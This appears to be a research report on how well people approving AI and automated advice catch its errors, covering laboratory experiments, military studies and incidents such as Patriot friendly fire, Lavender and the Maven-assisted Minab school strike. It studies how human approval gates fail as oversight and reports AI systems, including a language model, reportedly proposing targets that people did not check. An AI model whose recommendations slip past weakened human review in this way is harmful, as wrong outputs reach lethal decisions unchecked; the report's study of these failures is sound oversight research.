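Confidence labels have a more consistent effect on how readily people accept advice, but they don't reliably help people distinguish good advice from bad. In the 2024 experiment, "highly confident" meant that the Recommender was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate, and the researchers explained them to the participants. With the "somewhat confident" label, participants accepted 87% of good advice and rejected 74% of bad advice. With the "highly confident" label, they accepted 91% of good advice but rejected only 64% of bad advice. They also decided faster when the label showed high confidence. The label made no overall difference to accuracy.

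Approvers are most likely to miss the mistakes to which the software assigns the highest confidence, even though it is reasonable to trust advice more when it is right more often. In the first section's example, the planner undervalued rocket body C, but a confidence figure calculated from the same inputs could still have been high because the arithmetic was correct. The confidence figures that Joint Commercial Operations wants for its maneuver alerts may likewise shift operators' attention without improving their judgment.

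Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated confidence information reduced pilots' automation bias in decisions about ice on the aircraft. But many of the pilots reported rejecting any low-confidence advice, which is a poor rule when some of that advice is right.

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a more direct approach. Participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. These messages did not make their use of the advice more accurate or add to the benefits of higher transparency. Such reminders would be easy to adopt on an operations floor, and a supervisor might then believe the problem was under control.

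### Less time to decide

An operator may not have time to follow a reminder to check carefully. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the vehicle task. With less time, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not prevent time pressure from reducing accuracy.

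Accuracy in this task includes both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, so it could have fallen because people did either one less well. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, describe the result as a lower rate of detecting the software's errors. If they are right, time pressure weakened people's ability to catch errors, which is the reason for requiring their approval.

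In the other 2024 experiment, participants had up to 25 seconds and took about 11 on average to reach a correct decision. A 12-second limit for choosing between two vehicles therefore leaves almost no room for missions that take longer than average, which are probably the harder ones. If the screen shows more information, the operator still has only 12 seconds to compare it with the map.

The 2024 experiment with confidence labels counted a failure to answer in time as a wrong response. Its results therefore don't distinguish the delay a slow operator causes when a plan needs approval from the bad plan the same operator lets through when plans proceed unless vetoed in time.

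Time pressure can also lead people to leave more of the planning to software. In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analyzed how 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, matched missiles with planned missions. Each scenario lasted five minutes. In one, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left to revise the plan. Participants could ask the software at any point for a set of assignments that obeyed the fixed rules but usually wasn't the best available.

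Participants asked for the software's help more often in the scenario with the reversal, where the odds of making more requests doubled (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance didn't differ significantly between the scenarios, but with only 16 people, a real difference could have gone undetected. The software may also have made up for the lost time.

This is only indirect evidence about an approval gate, because requesting a plan is different from approving one that arrives unrequested. But the change of orders closely resembles the alert about satellite A in the first section's example. The researchers observed that participants who distrusted the software and tried to find the best plan by hand seemed to cope worst with the change. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the software but had felt under too much pressure to think clearly. The best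 performer under time pressure accepted the software's plan as good enough and then reassigned a pair of missiles. One of MACHINA's users asked for a similar final adjustment.

### When the advice is usually right

The Recommender in these experiments fails far more often than a planner in daily use should. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested whether the failure rate matters by giving 193 participants either a 65% or a 90% reliable version (*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*). Advice counted as reliable only if the information behind it was also accurate. Participants had 60 seconds to choose a vehicle and judge whether the Recommender had used accurate information. Half saw its final scores (medium transparency), and the others also saw how it had calculated those scores (high transparency).

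With medium transparency, participants accepted less of the good advice when the software was less reliable. High transparency, which showed the calculations, removed this problem. It did not help participants reject bad advice from the more reliable software. They rejected 65% of that advice with high transparency and 67% with medium transparency. With high transparency and the less reliable software, they rejected 76% of the bad advice.

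The evidence for the drop from 76% to 65% is suggestive but not firm. The drop was statistically significant in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, but a broader test showed no clear difference in the effect of reliability between the two levels of transparency. Each participant with the 90% reliable software also saw at most 12 wrong plans. Still, a drop is what one would expect if people check less when checking rarely finds anything.

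It is unclear whether participants ignored the calculations or read them without understanding them. Gegoff and colleagues suggest tracking eye movements to find out. If operators in a sensor crew don't look at the calculations, their unit needs to ask for fewer checks or give them a better reason to check. If they look but misunderstand, the unit needs a clearer display or more training.

One error in ten recommendations is still frequent by operational standards. Shayne Loft, one of the psychologists behind these experiments, says in the University of Western Australia's *Psychology research powers high-stakes performance* that people find it difficult to recover when automation works 99.9% of the time, as it does in parts of aviation, and that expecting them to intervene in very rare events "is asking a lot".

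The same level of skill is also less useful when errors are rare. Suppose an operator accepts 91% of good proposals and rejects 73% of bad ones, as the students with high transparency did in the 2024 experiment. If 10 proposals in 1,000 are bad, the operator will reject about seven of them, along with 89 good ones. In practice, the operator would probably become more inclined to agree, and so accept more of both the good and the bad proposals.

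### Routes for gathering intelligence

Planning a route for collecting intelligence resembles sensor allocation more than choosing between two vehicles does, because the collector has to visit several places under time restrictions. In *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024), Frame and colleagues tested software that helps people choose such routes. In the first experiment, each map showed two routes for two trucks, and participants selected the best plan. Those who used the software tended to adopt simpler rules of thumb, which led to better choices. In the second, each map showed a single route, and participants picked the best two routes one after the other. The software directly improved their decisions and reduced their perceived workload.

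This shows that relying on a shortcut can be sensible. A person who checks every detail of a sound route may waste time and change it for the worse. But better choices on average do not show whether participants would have noticed a bad recommendation, which an approval gate requires them to do.

A related experiment by Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, did include bad recommendations. In it, 247 people recruited online checked software's plans for delivery trucks and could accept or revise them. Each truck could visit up to two or three adjoining regions, and the goal was to collect as much revenue as possible. The proposed plans achieved 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible result. The researchers meant the flawed plans to look plausible but made sure a careful beginner could find and fix the faults.

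The choices in this task were linked somewhat like those in a sensor schedule, since changing one region could rule out another for the same truck. Participants trusted the 40% plans less than the perfect ones, so they noticed a difference in quality. Yet they performed significantly worse with any of the flawed plans than with the perfect one, even though they had no time limit.

Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the software's proposal, starting from it and adjusting too little. That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. A participant who accepted a perfect plan without reading it would get a perfect result, so performance should be better with perfect plans even if nobody anchors. To test for anchoring, the researchers would have needed a group that planned the same routes without a proposal. The link between the quality of the software's plan and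 the participant's result also weakened over the four maps and was no longer significant by the third, possibly because people learned to rely on the proposals less.

People who reported more familiarity with algorithms or with route planning trusted the software more and performed worse. These were online participants rating themselves, so the result doesn't show that experienced sensor crews would do worse. It does give a unit reason to test its crews instead of assuming that people who are confident with software are good checkers.

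### From two vehicles to a night of observations

The direction of the main findings is more likely to carry over to sensor allocation than the percentages are. A telescope crew could plausibly agree more often with a well-explained plan without catching more of its errors, and could become less accurate when rushed. But there is little reason to expect the crew's correct rejection rate to be near the students' 73%.

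Trained crews have knowledge and motivation that students lack, and much more practice. Even within the 2025 experiments, participants became faster and accepted more good advice in later blocks of missions. In the second experiment, high transparency improved sensitivity in the last block but not in the first. A crew that has used one display for a year might therefore benefit more from it than these experiments suggest, or might have stopped looking at most of it.

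The two-option format makes errors easier to catch, an advantage that training can't reproduce on an operations floor. Plan B is right whenever Plan A is wrong, so a participant who rejects bad advice has also found the answer. An operator who rejects a telescope schedule still needs a better one, and there may not be time for the planner to produce it. Checking also takes longer when there is more to compare. At 11 seconds per line, reading a 60-line schedule would take 11 minutes and still might not reveal an omitted object.

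Participants in the vehicle task can find the error using only the information on the screen. For example, they can check the map if they suspect that the Recommender has missed a storm. A telescope operator who suspects a wrong forecast, an outdated orbit or a mistaken priority may have to call another unit to check. A display of the planner's reasoning may therefore show the operator the plan's assumptions, but not whether they are true.

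The students also had the advantage of immediate feedback, so they could soon tell roughly how often the Recommender failed and what its failures looked like. A telescope operator without such feedback would base their trust in the planner more on its reputation and on the few failures that somebody happened to trace. The experiments can't show whether this would make operators too trusting or too suspicious.

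Most of these differences make a sensor operator's job harder, but one works in the operator's favor. The participants had no relevant knowledge beyond what the screen showed, and even the written mission statements had no bearing on the right answer. They therefore couldn't apply the kind of outside information that one of MACHINA's users wanted to bring to final approval. An operator who is poor at finding a miscalculated orbit among hundreds might still stop an observation after learning from a phone call an hour earlier that it would be unwise that night. The vehicle experiments test only the first ability. To test the second, researchers would have to give participants relevant news that the software did not have and count how often they used it.

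## Experiments with soldiers and cadets judging AI advice

The vehicle experiments mostly tested students, who have no military training, but researchers have also tested cadets, officers and other military personnel in the United States, Israel, Belgium and Australia. In several of these military experiments, participants resisted the AI's advice or paid it little attention, whereas legal and ethical scholars often assume that such people will defer to the machine (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). All the military experiments concerned identifying or attacking a target rather than allocating sensors, so they are evidence of how people with military training treat a machine's advice, but not of how many bad schedules a telescope crew would catch.

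### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practiced on five untimed pictures with feedback, then had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten test pictures. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

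The cadets first gave their own answer. They then received a teammate's identification and could keep their answer or change it. The instructions described the teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and in some rounds the cadets received none.

The comparison group came from a 2022 experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%.

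Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets' greater skill at the task may also have helped. In the practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while civilians identified only 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to their first answer. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill. The same analysis found no link between people's AI background and how often they followed wrong advice, which counts against AI education as the explanation. The groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

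In the full nine-country sample, Horowitz and Kahn did find a link between people's AI background and their reliance on the AI's advice. People with the least background were slightly averse to the advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among those with the most. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make a sensor crew too trusting if it gives them only a little background.

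The cadets paid much more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be than to whether it was human. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the difference between AI and human advisers was not statistically significant. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a well-tested adviser would be sensible on an operations floor where test results are reported honestly, but in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other one.

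### What the percentages leave out

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds. Since the advice was wrong about half the time, they followed it in about 8% of the roughly 258 rounds where it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, which covers only the wrong-advice rounds, predicts 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These larger figures are better estimates of how often wrong advice changes people's minds.

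The same correction makes the findings on aversion look odd. Cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4% of their 516 rounds, and civilians in 45.1% of their 1,592. If the advice was correct in only half of the rounds, both groups failed to follow correct advice about 90% of the time, which is hard to believe of cadets who could see the aircraft.

The explanation is probably that the researchers defined following advice as switching to it. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and then saw the AI agree, would apparently count as failing to follow correct advice. The 45% is therefore weak evidence of aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

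The definition also affects the wrong-advice figures. A cadet who made the same mistake as the AI again had no answer to switch, so would not count as following wrong advice. At an approval gate, that cadet would have accepted a bad proposal, so the 8.3% figure does not imply that cadets would correctly reject 91.7% of bad proposals.

The cadets also studied the picture and committed to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas an operator at most approval gates sees the planner's proposal first and may never form an independent opinion. A unit could copy the cadets' procedure for one urgent change, for example by asking the operator which satellite Telescope 1 should watch and only then showing the planner's choice, but it could hardly do so for every line of a long schedule.

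### Israeli personnel and strike recommendations

The largest of the military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in full in *AI for Military Support*, they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage.

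Shereshevsky writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. Neither Shereshevsky's essay nor the abstract gives the size of the difference. A large sample can provide strong evidence of even a small effect. For example, with 500 people in each group and approval rates near 50%, a gap of about six percentage points would be statistically significant.

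The experiments measured willingness to approve, not accuracy. The main question in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project description, is whether people defer more to AI or to human analysts. Researchers can answer that without knowing which strikes were justified, and the answer provides no hit rate or correct rejection rate. Someone who hesitates to bomb a building on a machine's recommendation may be showing either algorithm aversion or good judgment.

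Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias, but comparing two sources of advice can detect only a preference for one of them. Suppose a group approved 97% of the strikes that human officers recommended and 95% of equally well-supported strikes that the AI recommended. The comparison would show a slight aversion to AI, even though the group approved nearly every strike.

The second experiment gave participants more detailed information behind each recommendation, which a reader's summary beneath Schneier's post describes as three pieces of source data. Shereshevsky says the extra detail eliminated the gap between AI and human advice, while the abstract says only that explanations reduced aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations". Because no strikes were known to be wrong, we can't tell whether explanations helped people reject bad recommendations or just made the AI's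 advice easier to approve. Most of the vehicle experiments found no improvement in rejecting bad recommendations.

Another reader asked whether these personnel behaved differently because researchers were studying them, given reports that Israeli operators approved real targets in as little as 20 seconds. That is a fair question about every experiment of this kind, because participants know that someone will examine each answer, while an operator on a night shift may expect no one to check.

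### Four seconds to decide on an attack

Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. The rest were morally difficult because attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Each participant made 180 decisions, half with a 15-second limit and half with a 4-second limit. When participants received AI advice, they saw it after reading the scenario but before deciding.

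Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but the only effect they report on the attack rate came from the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong and 60% of the difficult ones. But an average attack rate can hide the AI's influence. If the AI wrongly recommended an attack in five scenarios and wrongly recommended restraint in five others, it could mislead a participant ten times without changing the average.

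*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint that gave cadets and officers the same kind of task, addresses this by including AI suggestions that were obviously wrong. AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations about whether to bomb, which is automation bias. Time pressure did not make this bias worse.

This seems to conflict with the vehicle experiment, in which a shorter time limit made people use advice less accurately. The tasks may explain the difference. Combining several weighted numbers to choose a vehicle takes time, while people may recognize at once that a suggestion to bomb civilians is wrong. Finding most errors in a telescope schedule is more like the vehicle task, because it requires comparing values, forecasts and earlier observations.

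The supplement to the preprint *Split-Second Decisions* adds a comparison with experienced officers. Five experts judged 55 scenarios to be morally demanding, and five more said whether they would attack in each. The researchers kept the 15 scenarios in which at least one of the second five would have attacked. On average, these experts chose to attack 20% of the time. Salatino and colleagues' participants attacked three times as often in what appear to be the same scenarios. The gap could reflect the experts' experience, or the difference between rating a scenario and playing it out against a clock. Either way, results from cadets may not apply to the senior people who approve difficult decisions.

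Participants in the Brussels experiment also rated how responsible they felt, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 without AI and 69 with it, and slightly lower with 4 seconds to decide than with 15. The small drop with AI matters because organizations often require approval to make someone answerable for the result, and that person may feel less responsible when a machine's recommendation is on the screen. The drop does not show that anyone made worse decisions.

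### Labels that made no difference

In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues in Australia tested AI that identifies what is on the screen without recommending an action. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes their experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee controlled the crosshair of a simulated remote weapon and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip a stranger approached or walked past friendly soldiers, carrying a rifle, a camera, a gun or a phone. The trainees could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

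Some clips had boxes and labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that recognizes objects. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others, but they made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted their own eyes. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same research, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people are confident about what they see.

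The finding of "no detectable difference" also doesn't rule out a small effect. The trainees' 972 decisions were divided among correct labels, wrong labels and no labels, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Judging labeled objects also differs from approving a plan, because a trainee could ignore the label and still do the whole job, whereas an operator at an approval gate has to respond to the planner's proposal.

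The nearest equivalent in space surveillance would be a tag on a satellite that reads "unusual maneuver". An experienced operator looking at the satellite's recent orbits might ignore a wrong tag, just as the trainees ignored wrong labels. But the trainees could see a man with a camera, while the operator is looking at orbits that software calculated and may have nothing more direct to compare with the tag.

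### Why some experiments find bias and others find aversion

The researchers measured different things, so these results conflict less than the words "bias" and "aversion" suggest. The Israeli study compared AI advice with human advice, while the Belgian and Australian studies compared decisions made with and without AI. Kahn and colleagues counted how often people changed their minds. A person could trust advice from a machine less than advice from an officer and still make more mistakes with the machine's help than without it.

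| Study | Participants | What they could check the AI against | Time per decision | Decisions per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | The picture, after giving their own answer | 7 or 10 seconds | 10 |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Source data, in the second experiment | Not in the abstract | Not in the abstract |
| Salatino and colleagues | 36 Belgian cadets and officers | A description of the scenario | 4 or 15 seconds | 180 |
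| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | The video itself | About 20 seconds | 12 |

Much of the resistance probably came from being able to check the advice. At West Point and in Australia, participants could see the evidence on the screen and needed no special knowledge to interpret it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by contrast, 135 undergraduates played drone operators and saw eight images at each destination, for 650 milliseconds each. When the advice came, they could compare it only with their memory of the images, and the researchers found that they trusted it too much. The participants were not soldiers, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the Australian explanation that people ignore a machine when they are sure of what they saw.

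Expected harm to civilians also makes soldiers more likely to reject a recommendation, but for a different reason. A soldier who doubts a strike recommendation can usually refuse it and leave things as they are, and refusal looks even safer when the strike could kill bystanders. Apparent distrust of the machine may therefore be partly a reluctance to kill on uncertain information. That reluctance does not fully explain the Israeli result, since participants were more willing to approve when a human officer supplied the information. But it may explain why the gap in approval was widest when expected collateral damage was high.

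Refusing a plan is seldom this safe in sensor allocation. In the first section's example, rejecting the new plan keeps both telescopes where they were and leaves A unobserved after its maneuver. An operator who refuses because something feels wrong is choosing a different risk. Doing nothing is the cautious choice, as it is with a strike, only when the observation is provocative, such as sending an inspection satellite close to a foreign spacecraft.

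Repetition is the condition these experiments reproduce least well. Participants who see only ten pictures or 12 clips can't learn that an adviser is nearly always right and stop checking its advice. Even the Belgian participants' 180 decisions are few compared with the number made in a month of shifts.

### Whether a telescope crew would accept more

Operators would probably accept AI advice more readily for a routine sensor allocation than for a strike. Horowitz and Kahn describe earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. The Israeli result suggests the same, but even its least harmful scenario was a strike, so telescope decisions are well outside the conditions tested. A telescope operator also has less at stake in each decision, and accepting the plan lets them move on to the next one.

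An experiment on repetitive work by Rieger and Manzey, summarized by Salatino and colleagues, offers some support. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each X-ray of luggage, and they agreed with many of the software's wrong recommendations. Screening, like sensor scheduling, involves a steady flow of similar decisions, though missing a weapon in a suitcase is a serious error.

Low stakes also make it easy to reject the planner's advice. An operator who prefers a familiar routine or has favorite objects to watch can overrule the planner without having to justify a death or a missed attack, and nobody may notice what was lost. MACHINA's users objected to software setting priorities for them, even though no strike was involved.

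High stakes do not reliably make people careful. The drone operators in *Split-Second Decisions* followed wrong advice when deciding whether to bomb. Emotion can also favor approval. According to a reader's summary beneath Schneier's post, Israeli personnel who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes. A telescope crew tracking rocket bodies would be unlikely to face that pressure.

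Operators still seem likely to accept routine changes more often, mainly because the proposals are numerous and hard to check, and only partly because the stakes are low. A high acceptance rate would not be a problem if nearly all the proposals were good, unless the few that operators rejected were the wrong ones. An operator who rejects whatever looks unfamiliar may turn down proposals in which the planner has found something a person would have missed, such as taking Telescope 2 off an object because a satellite that the telescope cannot see has maneuvered.

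A unit could test this with its own crews by giving the same operators a set of allocations, some deliberately flawed, and telling them that half support routine catalog upkeep and half support a strike in preparation. Both halves would need the same share of flawed plans, time limit and on-screen evidence, so that only the stakes differed. If operators accepted more of the routine plans, comparing the correct rejection rates for the two halves would show whether they also missed more errors in them.

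## What approval did in accidents and wartime targeting

Accidents and wartime strikes offer some evidence of what approval does outside the laboratory. In each case here, a person formally kept the authority to decide. The cases concern the use of force and are relevant to sensor allocation mainly as examples of how approval can fail. The bombing of an Iranian school in 2026 is more directly relevant, because earlier decisions about what to observe limited what anyone approving the strike could see.

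### Patriot crews who trusted a false classification

Patriot, the US Army's air defense missile system, uses radar to track and classify aircraft and missiles. In automatic mode, it fires at threats unless a person stops it (a veto window). In semiautomatic mode, it ranks the threats, but a person has to order each launch (an approval gate).

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system misclassified two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and its crews shot them down, killing three people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Patriot was in semiautomatic mode in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, and that a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified aircraft, so the approval step did not catch the error.

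In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found a chain of human and machine failures involving the displays, the software and how the Army operated the system. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have so little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics also faulted training that favored rote drills over judgment. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

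A separate British investigation into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that its training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, writes that the crews trusted the automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them.

### A crew that misread its own data

The Navy's Aegis combat system has much the same automatic functions as Patriot, but the Navy trained its crews to question the equipment and had several sailors help identify each aircraft. An Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, still caused a deadlier accident on July 3, 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board.

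Aegis recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. That probably overstates the system's role, because the crew had to draw that conclusion from the data. One sailor also reported a military code, which Navy investigators thought had come from another aircraft still on the ground.

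The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before. Navy investigators thought the stress may have distorted how the crew read the data. The display made the data easier to misread, because sailors had to compare successive altitude figures to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

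The Patriot crews accepted a machine's wrong conclusion, while the Vincennes crew acted against correct data from Aegis. The Vincennes failure is not a clear case of algorithm aversion, because Aegis had made no recommendation for the crew to reject. But it shows that giving people a larger part in the decision, the obvious remedy for the Patriot failures, also has risks.

The display problem applies to telescope crews more than the fear does. An operator who must compare figures in a column to tell whether an object's position is becoming less certain could misread the trend as the sailors did, especially with only two minutes to act.

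### Lavender and the 20-second approval

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told them that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that early in the war officers approved its targets with very little checking. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the same account, a sample check had found that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

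The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Both sides therefore agree that the software existed and organized intelligence. The 20-second reviews, the 37,000 names and the 10% error rate rest on anonymous testimony. Similar accounts from several officers are stronger evidence than one account, but nobody outside the military can check them against a log of approvals. The denial doesn't settle the question either, since some people could spend only 20 seconds on a review even if the rules require an independent examination. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, calls the reporting politically contested and uses it only to illustrate a wider pattern.

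If the officer's description is accurate, what the officer checks matters more than how long the check takes. Students in the vehicle experiments decided even faster and still rejected most of the wrong advice, because the evidence they needed was on the screen. Confirming that a target is a man can catch only the errors in which the software picked a woman. If the software picked the wrong man, he would pass no matter how carefully the officer checked.

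Shereshevsky raises a different concern, which applies even if every target is lawful. A traditional process might find 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Armed forces have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to strike everything the law allowed, and faster target production weakens that restraint. This argument does not transfer well to sensors, because the available telescope hours limit how many observations can be made, however many a planner proposes.

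### Maven in the campaign against Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a joint attack on Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders make decisions. Citing senior officials, Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

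The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every three minutes over the month. These figures don't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because planners can prepare targets long before a war and many officers can review them at the same time.

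Pentagon officials say that human commanders decide on strikes and that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. This describes the formal arrangement, but it isn't publicly known who approved each target, how long they had or how many proposals they rejected.

Accounts also differ on what the AI contributed. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and did not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Forces also struck about that many, so the second account may have confused targets suggested with targets struck. The difference may have been small in practice, because an officer in the middle of an attack could easily treat a list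 of points of interest as a list of targets.

Older test figures don't help much in judging the system. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The data are too old to describe the software used in 2026. They also measure object identification, which wasn't the skill that mattered most on the first day of the war, when the building was easy to see and the mistake was about who used it.

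### How a school stayed on the target list

The building was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 people killed in the strike, 123 of them children. By March, military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The New York Times reported that officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information that still labeled the school a military target.

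The school had once been part of the naval base next door, but a fence separated the two by 2016. Satellite images later showed public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the analyst's digital tool was not connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarizes. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

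Two further checks might have caught the mistake. One is target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target, though it is unclear whether Central Command used it. The other is an assessment by specialists in preventing civilian harm, who did not examine the site before the strike. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Pentagon office responsible for such work had been severely cut.

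In March, officials told The New York Times that they attributed the error to people and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Bloomberg's September report attributed a larger role to the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes what people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg. They said Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command staff had placed too much confidence in its recommendations. The system had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

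These accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in a database, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and people did not stop it. Maven's effect is harder to judge. In 1999, with no AI involved, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA supplied a wrong location based on old maps and military planners assumed the agency had verified it. Software may make the same assumption more tempting, because a recommendation produced that morning looks current even when the record behind it is years old.

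The official findings might settle this, but the Pentagon had not released them by November 26. Central Command received them in April, according to KEYT. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but his assessment does not show what that person saw or checked.

Central Command has changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven cannot correct the official databases itself, so a wrong entry can remain after the software flags it.

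### Whether people can check at that speed

On September 16, 2026, the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She cited Ukraine, where AI has shortened some decisions from hours to minutes.

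Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted less attention paid to how autonomous a system is and more to how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He also warned that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce very different outputs. Ten good proposals are therefore weaker evidence that a similar eleventh is good than the person approving them might think.

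The testimony consisted of arguments rather than measurements, and the reported statements include no figures for how long officers took or how many errors they caught. Still, the problem seems unlikely to ease by itself, because proposals are arriving faster. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that relies on software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. If commanders can get new options within seconds, checking them becomes the slowest part of the process and the natural place to try to save more time.

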